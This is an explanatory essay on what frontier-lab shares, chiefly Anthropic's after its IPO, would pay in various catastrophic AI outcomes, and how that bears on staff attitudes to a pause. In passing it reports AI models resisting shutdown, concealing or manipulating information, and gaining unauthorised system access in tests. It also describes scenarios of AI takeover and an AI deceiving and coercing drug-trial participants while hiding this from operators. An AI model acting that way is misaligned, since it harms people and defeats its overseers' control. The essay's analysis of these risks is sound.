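# What AI lab shares are worth if advanced AI goes badly, and how that shapes staff views of a pause

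## What lab staff own and why a pause affects it

Frontier labs such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind train the most capable AI models. They pay their staff partly in shares, and at Anthropic alone those shares have made thousands of people millionaires, at least on paper. Some of these people believe advanced AI could end in catastrophe, and some want the labs to pause development while researchers work on the danger. Two arguments about how owning shares should affect a person's view of a pause reach opposite conclusions.

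If AI kills everyone or wrecks the economy beyond repair, shares in the company that built it will pay nothing. A pause that makes such a catastrophe less likely therefore raises the chance that the shares ever pay. According to this worthless-shares argument, shareholders should welcome a pause out of self-interest, and the higher they think the risk is, the more they should welcome it.

The argument that capital will matter more applies to futures in which advanced AI goes well. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do nearly all the mental work people do, might push down what people can earn by working, so that income goes mainly to those who own capital. A stake in a leading lab might be about the best asset to own. On this view, a shareholder has a great deal to lose if her lab falls behind, so she should resist a pause, or at least one that rivals do not join.

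Each argument could be right about the futures it considers. How much weight an employee should give each one depends on how likely she thinks catastrophe is, how much a pause would reduce that chance, how much of its value the lab would keep during the pause, and what she owns.

### Shares, options and stock units

Staff equity mostly takes these forms:

- A share is a piece of the company that the employee already owns. Its value moves one for one with the share price.
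- An option is a right to buy a share at a fixed price, called the exercise price. The gain from using it is the share price minus the exercise price, and if the share price falls below the exercise price there is no gain to take.
- A restricted stock unit is a promise to hand over a share once the employee has met certain conditions, usually staying at the company for a set time. The employee pays nothing for the share, so the unit keeps some value as long as the share does.

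Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, cites company filings showing that Anthropic staff held about 1.8 billion options with an average exercise price of $2.91, and a little over 1.1 billion awards of other kinds. Anthropic went public at $83 a share in November 2026. At that price, the average option was worth about $80, so for most purposes it behaves like a share.

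A fall in the share price hits options with a high exercise price harder than ordinary shares. Suppose a later recruit has options with an exercise price of $60 (an invented figure). With the share at $83, each option is worth $23 if exercised now. If a pause cut the share price by 30%, to about $58, a colleague's ordinary shares would keep 70% of their value, while the recruit's options would bring nothing that day. The options might recover later, since they usually last for years.

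Vesting is the schedule on which promised equity becomes the employee's own. Under a common American four-year schedule, a quarter of the grant vests at the end of the first year and the rest vests monthly or quarterly over the next three. Someone whose equity vests monthly and who leaves after eighteen months keeps 37.5% of the grant and normally forfeits the remainder. A pause may lower the price of unvested equity, and some people may also lose the jobs on which their vesting depends, particularly those who train new models.

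Their financial stake gives staff little voting power. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the American public, staff other than the founders receive a special class of stock, Class E, which carries votes on a few limited matters and no claim on the company's money. The seven founders hold 50.1% of the general voting power through another class that also has no economic rights. The Class E votes may still matter, since Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and employees acting together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the independent body that elects most of the board. Staff at any lab can also exert influence by leaving. A lab that pauses against its researchers' wishes may lose them to a rival that has not paused, where the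 work would continue.

### Paper wealth and cash

An employee's wealth on paper is the number of shares she holds times the latest price. It becomes cash only when she sells, which she may be unable to do for long periods, and its value can change a lot in the meantime. Fore (2026), in *There are now more centimillionaires at Anthropic than all of L.A*, put the holdings of Anthropic's staff and founders at roughly $433 billion when the share closed its first day at $97.17. The price then fell to about $88, which would proportionally reduce the total by some $40 billion, though Fore gives a larger figure for the drop.

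Before a company goes public, an employee may owe tax when she exercises options or when her stock units turn into shares, but have no market in which to sell some of them to pay it. 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report on OpenAI's share buyback, describes this as a problem that grows the longer a company stays private, and as one reason companies arrange share sales for their staff.

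In a tender offer, a private company or investors offer to buy shares from the company's staff at a set price. Staff who accept turn part of their stake into cash and keep the rest as shares.

When a company lists its shares on a stock exchange, anyone can buy them, and their price changes from minute to minute. A company's first sale of shares to the public is called an initial public offering, or IPO. Anthropic held its IPO on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026.

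A lock-up is a period after a company goes public when insiders, including staff, may not sell their shares. During those months, staff are exposed to any change in the share price, including one caused by a pause.

Anthropic's lock-up is looser than most because it lets staff sell a little of their stock immediately and more in stages, but most of the stock still can't be sold. According to the prospectus figures in MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), non-founder insiders could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day, while lock-up and similar agreements cover about 15.5 billion, including options, stock units and notes that convert into shares.

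### How much staff own

The IPO valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion. At that price, Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth*, put the combined holdings of its 5,300 employees at $232 billion, which is about 15% of the company and an average of roughly $44 million each. Separately, the seven founders had about $19.9 billion each. Together, the founders and employees own around a quarter of the company.

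Published valuations of Anthropic differ by hundreds of billions of dollars, largely because they count different things. A value of $1.5 trillion at $83 a share implies about 18 billion shares, but MarketWatch lists 13.4 billion outstanding. The larger number evidently includes options, stock units and notes that have not yet become shares. The outstanding shares alone are worth about $1.1 trillion at $83. The staff total probably also includes equity that staff do not yet own. At the same price, the options and awards in Cameron's account are worth about $235 billion after subtracting the options' exercise price, very close to Fore's $232 billion. Filings usually list awards whether or not they have vested, so some of this money still depends on people staying.

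The average also hides a very uneven spread. Hill, a firm that invests in private companies, estimated how many employees had passed each mark at the offer price. Cameron and Fore cite its figures for the larger stakes, and IANS's *Anthropic IPO creates over 5,000 of its employees millionaires* (2026) adds that about 5,100 staff held more than $1 million. Subtracting each group from the next gives this rough picture:

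| Estimated stake | Employees | Part of the workforce |
|---|---|---|
| Over $100 million | about 600 | 11% |
| $10 million to $100 million | about 2,200 | 42% |
| $1 million to $10 million | about 2,300 | 43% |
| Under $1 million | about 200 | 4% |

These figures are model estimates, not recorded holdings. CNBC separately counted at least 400 early hires with more than $100 million. But the table does give an estimate for the median employee, a little over $10 million, which is far below the $44 million average.

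Early employees probably hold far more than recent ones. Anthropic had fewer than 1,000 employees at the end of 2024, according to IANS, so at least 4,300 of the present staff arrived later. If nearly all of the 600 largest holders were there before 2025, then more than half of the employees from that period have over $100 million each. A typical recent recruit is more likely to hold several million dollars, much of which may not have vested.

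Staff ownership of OpenAI is harder to estimate because the company is private and does not have to publish a breakdown. OpenAI was reportedly valued at $1.25 trillion in November 2026 (Deutscher 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). In the summer, it bought back about $7 billion of stock from current and former staff at a valuation of $852 billion. They had therefore owned at least the shares they sold, which came to less than 1% of the company, but the sale is little guide to what they own now. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called an IPO now "ill-advised" (Randall 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization*), and the company will not list before 2027. Until then, staff depend largely on tender offers to turn their shares into cash.

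Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, whose shares also get their value from search, advertising and cloud computing. A pause in frontier AI would affect DeepMind's staff too, but a much smaller part of what they own depends on frontier AI.

### Kinds of pause

A pause affects these holdings because most of their value depends on future growth. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion. At that rate, yearly revenue would be about $67 billion, and the IPO valued the company at about 22 times that amount. Gerry Tsoukalas, a professor at Oxford's Saïd Business School, told Cameron that Anthropic must now grow into "a valuation that assumes it wins at absolutely everything". Much of the growth investors expect would have to come from better models, which a pause would delay.

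How much a pause affects a shareholder depends heavily on who pauses. In a unilateral pause, one lab stops or slows frontier development while its rivals continue. Customers and researchers can move to a competitor whose models keep improving. In a coordinated pause, all the leading labs stop or slow together. They need some way to check that everyone complies, because a lab that suspects its rivals of training in secret is in the same position as one pausing alone.

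The labs' leaders have mostly talked about a coordinated pause. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow the improvement of their most advanced models, and Altman agreed that the industry should pace itself. As Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing from the following month, the company would accept outside evaluators working inside it without waiting for others, but the rest of the plan had to apply across the industry. Mowshowitz also takes the filing to say that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to build better AI, which a serious pause would restrict. Even an employee who thought only of her shares could therefore consistently support a coordinated pause and oppose a unilateral one.

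The effect of a pause also depends on what the labs stop doing. If a lab pauses training, it stops building more capable models for a time but can keep selling the ones it has, so revenue continues. It still owes money for computing power it has already reserved. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments for computing power at roughly $800 billion, though some of that capacity serves customers and would stay in use.

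During a pause in releases, the lab withholds new models from customers but may keep training them. It loses or postpones sales, but its technical position suffers much less. If the pause is short, it probably hurts shareholders less than a pause in training would. It also gives less protection against catastrophe, because a dangerous model can do harm inside the lab or escape before release.

### An example employee

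Every calculation from here on uses the same hypothetical employee of a frontier lab. She owns $10 million of vested shares in the lab, has little other wealth, and believes there is a 10% chance of catastrophe without a pause. These figures are illustrative.

These figures are not far-fetched, though. A $10 million stake is near the middle of Hill's estimates for Anthropic, although those estimates probably include unvested equity and hers is all vested. Randall quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems do what people intend) at Anthropic, as putting the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Other employees will put it much lower, and some will put it higher.

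Each detail affects the calculation. Her shares have vested, so she keeps them if she resigns or loses her job because of a pause. They are ordinary shares, so there is no exercise price to subtract. She has little other wealth, so if the share price halves, her wealth nearly halves too. A founder with $20 billion could lose 90% of it and live as before, so the same calculation would be a much weaker guide to what a founder wants. The 10% is her own estimate, and the investors who set the share price may have a different one.

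## What a share pays in each kind of bad outcome

The employee's 10% chance of catastrophe covers outcomes with very different effects on her shares. Some would leave no company, no market and no one alive to own shares, while in others the lab would stay in business and a patient shareholder might recover most of her money.

In any given outcome, her shares bring her something only if four conditions hold:

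- The company still exists, or a successor has taken on its obligations.
- Courts and markets still honour her claim. This matters more for a company that pays no dividends, which is how Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's plans, because she can then get cash only by selling to somebody who trusts that the claim is good.
- She is alive to use the money.
- Money still buys things she wants.

If any one condition fails completely, the shares are worth nothing to her. The effects of partial failures multiply. Suppose a disaster halves the share price and raises the price of everything she buys by a quarter. Her stake then buys 0.5 ÷ 1.25, or 40%, of what it would have bought otherwise. "Payoff" here means the buying power of her stake after the outcome, as a percentage of its buying power if nothing had gone wrong.

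### What Anthropic tells investors

US securities law requires companies to tell buyers of their shares what could go wrong. Anthropic filed its prospectus on October 26, 2026, and the risk section is unusually long. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, puts it at about 30% of the document. The same section of Meta's filing had 15,600 words, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*.

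Most coverage has focused on one sentence, which DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) prints in full. Anthropic writes that "concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers", and by regulators and others, that sufficiently advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if it lacks appropriate safeguards. Anthropic is reporting other people's concerns about a conditional risk, and it gives no probability. Mowshowitz complains that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and thinks Anthropic is playing the danger down. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has been blunter elsewhere. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, which places the example employee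 at the bottom of his range.

Chakravorti objects that Anthropic counts harms only where they might become a cost to the company, and he wants it to publish a second document about harms to everyone else. An employee working out what her shares would pay needs to know which harms could cost Anthropic money. But Chakravorti also points out that shareholders may later have to pay for harm to outsiders. How much of that harm they would pay for varies enormously from one disaster to another.

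### Human extinction

All four conditions fail, so the payoff is zero. The worthless-shares argument is correct about this outcome, but it may not give anyone much more reason to prevent it. An employee who expects the catastrophe to kill her and everyone she knows already has a far stronger motive than a $10 million stake could give her.

Shares, bonds and gold all pay nothing if everyone dies, so an investor can ignore the possibility of extinction when choosing between them. The possibility still matters when she is judging a pause, because a pause may change how likely extinction is, and with it the chance that she will be alive to own anything.

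### AI systems in control, with people alive

Suppose AI systems come to run the economy and the state, and people can no longer overrule them, but most people survive. Nothing like this has happened before, so any estimate of what a share would pay is a guess. The payoff would depend a lot on how the systems came to be in charge.

If AI systems took control against human resistance, shares in the lab that built them seem like one of the worst assets to own. A lab's main assets are its models and computing power, and the systems would have taken both. They might let people keep their houses and farmland but still have no reason to pay the shareholders of a company they no longer obeyed. Anthropic describes a mild version of this problem in its prospectus. It warns that more autonomous systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention", and it discloses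 that in tests its own models have made "attempts to resist shutdown, conceal or manipulate information", as quoted by DMNews.

People might also hand over control gradually, by letting AI run more and more companies and public offices because it does the work better. The legal system could then continue without a break. The lab and its share register would still exist, and courts would still enforce the register, even if the judges were AI systems. The employee might be very rich but have no say in anything important. People disagree about how long property claims would last in such a world, but a gradual handover would not in itself make her shares worthless on the day people lost control.

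So the payoff could be anywhere from zero to the full amount. After a forcible takeover, something close to zero seems much more likely.

### A disaster caused by the holder's own company

In a survivable disaster, people, courts and markets still function. The employee is almost certainly alive, and her money still has value. The value of her shares is uncertain because it depends on whether the company survives and how much is left for shareholders after it meets its other obligations.

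Three industrial disasters give some idea of the range:

| Company and disaster | Share price before | Share price after | Fall | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Union Carbide: Bhopal gas leak, December 1984 | about $49 | about $35 within two weeks | about 28% | company bought back over half its shares for $85 each in cash and debt, early 1986 |
| BP: Deepwater Horizon oil spill, April 2010 | about $60 | about $27 in late June 2010 | 55% | above $45 in early 2011 |
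| TEPCO: Fukushima nuclear accident, March 2011 | 2,121 yen | 148 yen in June 2011 | 93% | briefly above 1,000 yen in 2024 |

The BP prices are for its New York-listed shares. The later prices are not adjusted for inflation or overall stock market movements, so they make the recoveries look somewhat stronger than they were.

Bhopal did by far the most harm to people but the least lasting harm to shareholders. Gas from a pesticide plant run by Union Carbide's Indian subsidiary injured more than 500,000 people. It killed more than 5,000 by the Indian government's eventual count, and several times that by other estimates. A year later the chemical company GAF tried to buy Union Carbide. To fend it off, Union Carbide offered its shareholders a package worth $85 a share, far above the price before the leak. The takeover fight produced that gain, which was possible because Union Carbide owned valuable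 businesses unrelated to Bhopal, including Eveready batteries.

In 1989 Union Carbide settled with the Indian government for $470 million, though India had originally asked for about $3.3 billion. The settlement cost shareholders roughly 50 cents a share, and the share price rose on the news. Shareholders had recovered within about a year. Many of the victims never recovered, and most of the injured initially received 25,000 rupees each, less than $1,000. In 2023 India's Supreme Court rejected a government request for more money from the company.

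The Deepwater Horizon explosion killed 11 workers and sent millions of barrels of oil into the Gulf of Mexico. BP lost more than half its market value in about two months. It set up a $20 billion compensation fund and suspended its dividend, which came back in early 2011 at half the old rate. By 2018 BP put its total costs at about $65 billion, over a hundred times what Union Carbide paid for Bhopal, before adjusting for inflation. BP could pay because it had profitable oil and gas fields all over the world. People who had lost income from fishing or tourism received billions of dollars between them, but American courts later dismissed most of the individual health claims that clean-up workers brought.

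Shareholders did much worse at Fukushima. A tsunami knocked out the cooling at a nuclear plant owned by TEPCO, the utility that supplies Tokyo, and three reactors melted down. About 160,000 people left their homes. Authorities have attributed only one death to radiation, but they link more than 2,000 deaths in the prefecture to the evacuation and its strains. Japanese law does not cap what a nuclear operator owes for an accident, and compensation has passed 10 trillion yen, most of it advanced through a government-backed fund. In 2012 the state put 1 trillion yen into TEPCO and took a majority of the votes. The company survived and continued to supply Tokyo with power. Its old shareholders kept a small part of what they had owned and received no dividends in the decade that followed.

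Shareholders' losses in these cases depended on the size of the legal bill and the value of the businesses the disaster left untouched, and had little to do with the number of people hurt. Union Carbide faced a small bill and BP a huge one, but both had plenty of other business. TEPCO owed more than it could pay and also lost the use of its reactors.

Shares in a frontier lab that caused a disaster would probably fare more like TEPCO's. The lab's products all come from the same few models, trained in much the same way, and it has no separate business like a battery division, so a fault that killed people would cast doubt on everything it sells. Its share price also depends on expected growth, which investors can revise within hours.

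Anthropic's commitments for computing power make this worse. Mills reports from the prospectus that some of the contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand, and that missing certain obligations could trigger defaults on others. Customers can cut their usage fairly quickly, so after a serious incident, revenue might drop within weeks while the minimum payments stayed the same. If the company failed, it would have to pay suppliers and lenders before shareholders.

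Insurance would probably not fill the gap. Nolan quotes Anthropic telling investors that the harm from a catastrophic incident may be more than any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", can cover. Insurers have been reducing their cover for much smaller AI risks. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), citing The Information, reports that by April 2026 American state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. Semafor describes traditional insurers as unable to offer AI companies enough cover, and notes that Anthropic was to pay part of a $1.5 billion settlement with authors from its own funds.

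Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash at $131 billion before the share sale, about twice BP's total bill for Deepwater Horizon. A lab with that much cash could survive a disaster on that scale if its customers stayed, though it needs much of the money for its computing contracts. A government might also rescue a lab it considered strategically important, but the Japanese government's rescue of TEPCO did little for the company's existing shareholders.

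Small incidents seem to cost shareholders hardly anything. Mills reports that four of Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, and in one case a model reached someone's personal information. Anthropic disclosed this in October and sold $81 billion of shares the following month.

For the example employee, a payoff between zero and about 80% seems reasonable. Zero corresponds to bankruptcy, and 80% is roughly where BP's share price stood nine months after the explosion, relative to its price before.

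### A disaster caused by a rival

If another lab causes the disaster, the employee's company owes the victims nothing but may still lose a great deal. Anthropic warns that "a significant safety incident involving any frontier AI could trigger broad reputational damage", along with public backlash and sweeping new regulation, even if its own models did no harm (quoted in Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*).

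The nuclear industry after Fukushima is a good test of this warning. Kansai Electric, the utility that serves Osaka, had no accident, but most of its reactors stayed shut. By the end of 2012, it had lost more than half its market value. Shares in Cameco, a Canadian uranium miner, fell by about a fifth within days of the accident.

In Germany, the government ordered the oldest reactors offline that same week and passed a law that summer to end nuclear power by 2022. Over 2011, shares in RWE, a large utility with several reactors, fell by about 45%, and shares in its competitor E.ON fell by about 27%. The main German share index fell by about 15%, so some of the utilities' losses had other causes. The utilities sued, and in 2021 the government agreed to pay them a total of about €2.4 billion, which covered only a small part of what RWE's shareholders had lost.

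The oil industry suffered less after Deepwater Horizon. The American government stopped new deepwater drilling in the Gulf for several months, then let it resume under stricter rules, and oil companies with no part in the spill went back to work.

The difference is partly whether people blamed a company or a technology. Many voters and politicians concluded from Fukushima that nuclear power itself was unsafe. After the Gulf spill they mostly blamed BP and its contractors, and there was no quick substitute for oil. If a rival lab causes an AI disaster and people decide it was careless, its customers may move to a lab with a better safety record. Anthropic courts business customers by stressing safety, as Ortutay notes, so its shares might gain. If people instead decide that nobody can control frontier AI, governments may restrict all the labs at once, and a good safety record might not help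 much.

A range of 40% to 120% is therefore plausible. The low end is slightly worse than what happened to Kansai Electric and RWE because a lab has less to fall back on than a utility with coal and gas plants.

### Government seizure

A government might take over a lab because its technology had become too dangerous or too useful to leave in private hands. The company would still exist, perhaps with the same staff. The shareholder would be alive, and money would still have value. Her payoff would depend almost entirely on which shares the government took and what it paid for them.

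Press accounts differ on whether Anthropic warns investors about a government takeover. Nolan lists possible nationalisation among the political risks in the prospectus, but Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, writes that the filing may leave out this risk.

The Fifth Amendment to the American constitution requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property. Porcaro explains what this might mean with an imaginary company that has 100 million shares at $2 each:

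- The government could take all the shares and pay about $200 million. Shareholders might sue for more, or argue that the president needed approval from Congress, but if the courts upheld the seizure they would get roughly the market price.
- It could take 51% of the shares for $102 million and run the company as majority owner. The remaining shareholders would keep their shares and might find it hard to win compensation, especially if the business carried on more or less as before.
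- If the company had separate shares that carried control, it could take only those.

The last approach could be used on Anthropic, because the Long-Term Benefit Trust and the founders control it through special shares with no claim on its money. Porcaro thinks a court would probably award something for these shares, since control of Anthropic is worth a lot, but perhaps far less than the $1.4 trillion valuation the company was then aiming for.

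None of that compensation would go to ordinary staff shareholders. They would keep their shares, but the lab would now answer to the government. Porcaro thinks they might have a surprisingly weak case in court, because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must weigh the public good alongside shareholders' returns. The legal approach is untried, and Porcaro thinks judges might be sceptical and engineers might leave.

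The US government took control of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in September 2008 without buying out their shareholders. Fannie Mae's shares fell from about $7 to under $1 on the next trading day. However, both companies were close to insolvency, whereas a lab seized for its strategic value might be in excellent financial health. Its shares could fall less if investors expected the government to let it keep selling to businesses.

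Even if the government bought every share at the market price, an employee might end up worse off than she had hoped, because she would receive $10 million in cash but lose any later growth. If the government acted during an emergency, the market price might already have collapsed. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) raises the same problem, because it proposes that the government step in after investors have turned away, when fair compensation could be very little.

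Governments can also lower a lab's value without taking anything they have to pay for, and they rarely compensate shareholders for doing so. In February 2026, President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War labelled the company a supply-chain risk. According to Nolan, a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the label in September, and the company has asked the full court to rehear the case. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic also had to send senior technical staff to Washington in June to argue against an export control.

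A full buyout before any panic would pay close to 100% of the current price. If the government seized the control shares and ran the lab as a government project for years, shareholders might get 10%.

### Power in a few hands

In a passage Nolan quotes, Anthropic also warns that AI could "concentrate power and wealth both within and between countries" in ways that destabilise the world. In the extreme case, a handful of owners or officials would have AI systems to do their work and enforce their decisions, and would no longer need anyone else's cooperation. The lab would probably still exist and most people would be alive. Money would buy ordinary goods, though perhaps not safety or influence. The main doubt is whether anyone would honour a small shareholder's claim.

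Legal ownership gives limited protection once the people in power stop respecting it. In 2003 the Russian oil company Yukos was worth about $40 billion. After its largest shareholder fell out with President Putin, the authorities arrested him, demanded huge tax payments from the company and auctioned off its main oil fields to collect them. Yukos went bankrupt in 2006, leaving its ordinary shareholders, who had no part in the quarrel, with worthless shares.

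An employee might hope for better if the people who ended up in control ran her own lab. Her shares would then be a claim on perhaps the most valuable organisation in the world and could be worth many times their present price. But she could not enforce that claim. People who no longer needed investors, customers or employees could issue themselves new shares until hers were a negligible fraction, or never pay anything out. Her payoff would depend on their goodwill, or on whether they still found it useful to keep promises.

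This outcome therefore has the widest range of all, from nothing to several times the value of her stake today.

### Comparing the payoffs

The ranges below are rough judgements based on these precedents and arguments. They apply to ordinary shares, not to options.

| Outcome | Payoff | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 0% | Nobody is left to own, pay or sell anything |
| AI systems in control, people alive | 0% to 100% | Near zero after a forcible takeover, but the legal system might survive a gradual one |
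| Disaster caused by the holder's company | 0% to 80% | Depends on the legal bill and on whether customers stay; a lab has few unrelated businesses to fall back on |
| Disaster caused by a rival | 40% to 120% | No damages to pay, but governments may restrict every lab; customers may also switch to a safer one |
| Government seizure | 10% to 100% | A full buyout pays the market price; taking only the control shares may pay staff nothing |
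| A few people holding most power | 0% to several times the stake | The claim is worth whatever those in power choose to honour |

The argument that shares would be worthless holds for extinction but only partly for other bad outcomes. How much this matters to the example employee depends on which outcomes her 10% covers. Suppose her stake will be worth $10 million if nothing goes wrong. If the whole 10% is extinction, the risk lowers the stake's expected value by $1 million, so a pause that removed the risk at no cost to the company would be worth $1 million to her as a shareholder. If half of the 10% is extinction and the other half is disasters that leave her with 50% of the stake's value on average, the figure drops to $750,000. If the 10% covers only those disasters, it is $500,000, and a pause that cost the lab more than about 5% of its value would leave her financially worse off even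 if it removed the risk completely.

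## What limited liability leaves out

Limited liability means that shareholders can lose what they invested but do not owe the company's debts or damages. If a lab does more harm than it can pay for, its victims can claim whatever the company has left, but normally can't claim a shareholder's house or savings. As a shareholder, the example employee could lose her $10 million of shares and nothing more. Victims might sue her for her own negligence at work, but not merely for owning shares.

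Limited liability makes it easier to raise money from strangers, because they can buy shares without studying everything the company might do wrong. It also means that shareholders keep all the gains from a risky decision, while losses beyond what the company can pay fall on other people.

For a company without debt, write V for the company's value and L for the damages it owes. Shareholders as a group receive V − L, or zero if L is larger than V:

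shareholders' payoff = max(V − L, 0)

Suppose a lab is worth $1 trillion before paying damages. Damages of $200 billion would leave its shareholders with $800 billion. Damages of $1 trillion would leave them with nothing, and so would damages of $20 trillion, so the additional $19 trillion would cost them nothing.

L includes only what courts make the company pay. This can be far less than the harm, even when the company has plenty of money, as Union Carbide did after Bhopal.

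### The judgment-proof problem

Lawyers call someone "judgment proof" if they can't pay in full the damages they owe. The economist Steven Shavell points out in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that a person with $30,000 will treat an accident that makes him liable for $100,000 exactly like one that makes him liable for $30,000.

In Shavell's model, a company with assets y might cause an accident that does harm h. It can take care at a cost of x, which lowers the probability of an accident, p(x). The best level of care for society as a whole minimises the cost of care plus the expected harm:

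x + p(x)h

Suppose the company must pay for any harm it causes, as far as its assets allow, and cares only about its average result. If y is less than h, it will minimise a smaller sum:

x + p(x)y

A company that could cause more harm than its assets can cover spends too little on care. Shavell proves that a company with few enough assets takes no care at all. The company may also enter a business it should have stayed out of. His example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets, which might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses.

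Whether frontier labs are judgment proof depends on the size of the damages. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) considers damages of $20 billion, about the most that commercial insurers will cover for one company. Trout, who works for an AI insurance start-up, concludes that Alphabet and the other technology giants could pay this much but that many smaller AI companies could not. He was unsure about Anthropic, which he valued at about $60 billion. Anthropic has since become much richer and could now pay $20 billion from its cash, though no lab could pay $20 trillion.

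### A gamble that favours shareholders

Suppose a lab worth $1 trillion can take a risky step, such as training a much more capable model before finishing its safety work. The step has a 95% chance of adding 10% to the company's value and a 5% chance of leaving the company worthless and doing $20 trillion of harm to other people.

The expected value of the company after the step is 0.95 × $1.1 trillion, or $1.045 trillion, so shareholders gain $45 billion on average. The expected harm to others is 0.05 × $20 trillion, or $1 trillion, which is more than 20 times the shareholders' gain. If the shareholders had to pay for all the harm, they would lose $955 billion on average, so they would reject the step.

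With limited liability, the step is profitable for shareholders as long as the chance of ruin is below about 9.1%. If they had to pay for all the harm, it would be profitable only below about 0.5%. Between those two figures, shareholders can gain from a decision that is terrible for everyone else.

### How extinction enters the calculation

Shareholders do have a financial reason to care about extinction. The step in the example would add $100 billion to the company's value without the 5% risk, but adds $45 billion on average with it. The risk therefore costs shareholders $55 billion, and a well-informed investor would take that into account.

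But the cost to shareholders would be the same $55 billion if the 5% were a chance of ordinary bankruptcy that hurt nobody outside the company, because they lose their stake either way. On the worthless-shares argument, shareholders gain when the chance of extinction falls. That is correct, but they would gain just as much from an equal fall in the chance of bankruptcy.

Each percentage point of extinction risk costs the shareholders of a $1 trillion company about $10 billion. With about 8 billion people alive, it also means 80 million expected deaths. Shareholders who cared only about their investment would therefore spend at most about $125 to prevent each expected death.

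### Why options and debt encourage more risk

Once the share price has fallen below an option's exercise price, the holder loses nothing more that day if it falls further. When the share is at $83, the recruit with the $60 exercise price would gain $23 by exercising an option. If the risky step succeeds, the share rises 10% to $91.30, and that gain rises 36% to $31.30. If the company is ruined, she loses the $23, while a colleague with an ordinary share loses $83.

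Debt has a similar effect on ordinary shares. Suppose the $1 trillion company owes lenders $400 billion, so its shares are worth $600 billion. Success adds $100 billion, all of which goes to the shareholders. If the company is ruined, the lenders bear $400 billion of the $1 trillion loss. The shareholders' average gain rises from $45 billion to $65 billion, and the extra $20 billion comes from the lenders.

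| What the person holds | Average gain or loss from the step | Highest chance of ruin at which the step still pays |
|---|---|---|
| Shares, if owners had to pay for all harm | −95.5% | 0.5% |
| Shares in a company with no debt | +4.5% | 9.1% |
| Shares in a company with $400 billion of debt | +10.8% | 14.3% |
| Options with an exercise price of $60, company with no debt | +29% | 26.5% |

The figures for options assume that the holder exercises straight after the result. An option with years left is worth more than $23 today, so the real difference is smaller. The difference is very small for Anthropic's average option, which behaves almost like a share. Recent recruits whose options have high exercise prices have the strongest financial reason to gamble.

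Debt also leaves less for victims. *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (Hansmann and Kraakman, 1991) explains that in a bankruptcy, lenders with collateral are paid before the victims, who share what remains with the other creditors. Lenders who can see the risk can protect themselves by charging higher interest or restricting what the company does. The victims usually had no dealings with the company, so they had no chance to set terms.

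### Unlimited liability for shareholders

Hansmann and Kraakman propose ending limited liability for harm to outsiders. If a company couldn't pay, each shareholder would owe part of the remaining damages in proportion to her holding. In their example, a hotel fire causes $200 million more damage than the company can pay for, and an investor who owns 5% of it owes $10 million. They note that California had proportional unlimited liability from 1849 to 1931 without crippling its economy.

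The proposal would make shareholders more careful about disasters whose damage somewhat exceeds the company's value. It would do much less to make them careful about a disaster that causes $20 trillion in damage. The example employee's $10 million in shares is 0.001% of a $1 trillion lab, so she would owe 0.001% of the damage, or $200 million. She could pay little of that, because she has few other assets and her shares would be worthless. Hansmann and Kraakman acknowledge that personal bankruptcy limits what shareholders would pay in practice, even under unlimited liability.

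They also need a rule for which shareholders have to pay. Under their rule, liability falls on whoever owns the shares when victims file claims, when managers learn that claims are very likely, or when the company dissolves without a successor, whichever comes first. An employee who helped build a dangerous system but sold her shares before anyone noticed the problem would owe nothing as a shareholder.

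The proposal to make shareholders personally liable can't deter them from risking extinction, because nobody would be left to sue or to pay. Any remedy for extinction risk has to impose its cost beforehand.

### Damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate. He proposes that ordinary courts make companies pay for that risk when they cause a smaller accident that could easily have been much worse.

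His *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, from the same year, has a worked example. An AI system running a drug trial deceives and coerces people into taking part, and hides this from its operators. A hundred participants suffer $100,000 of harm each, or $10 million altogether. The court finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so on top of compensation, each participant receives $20 million in punitive damages.

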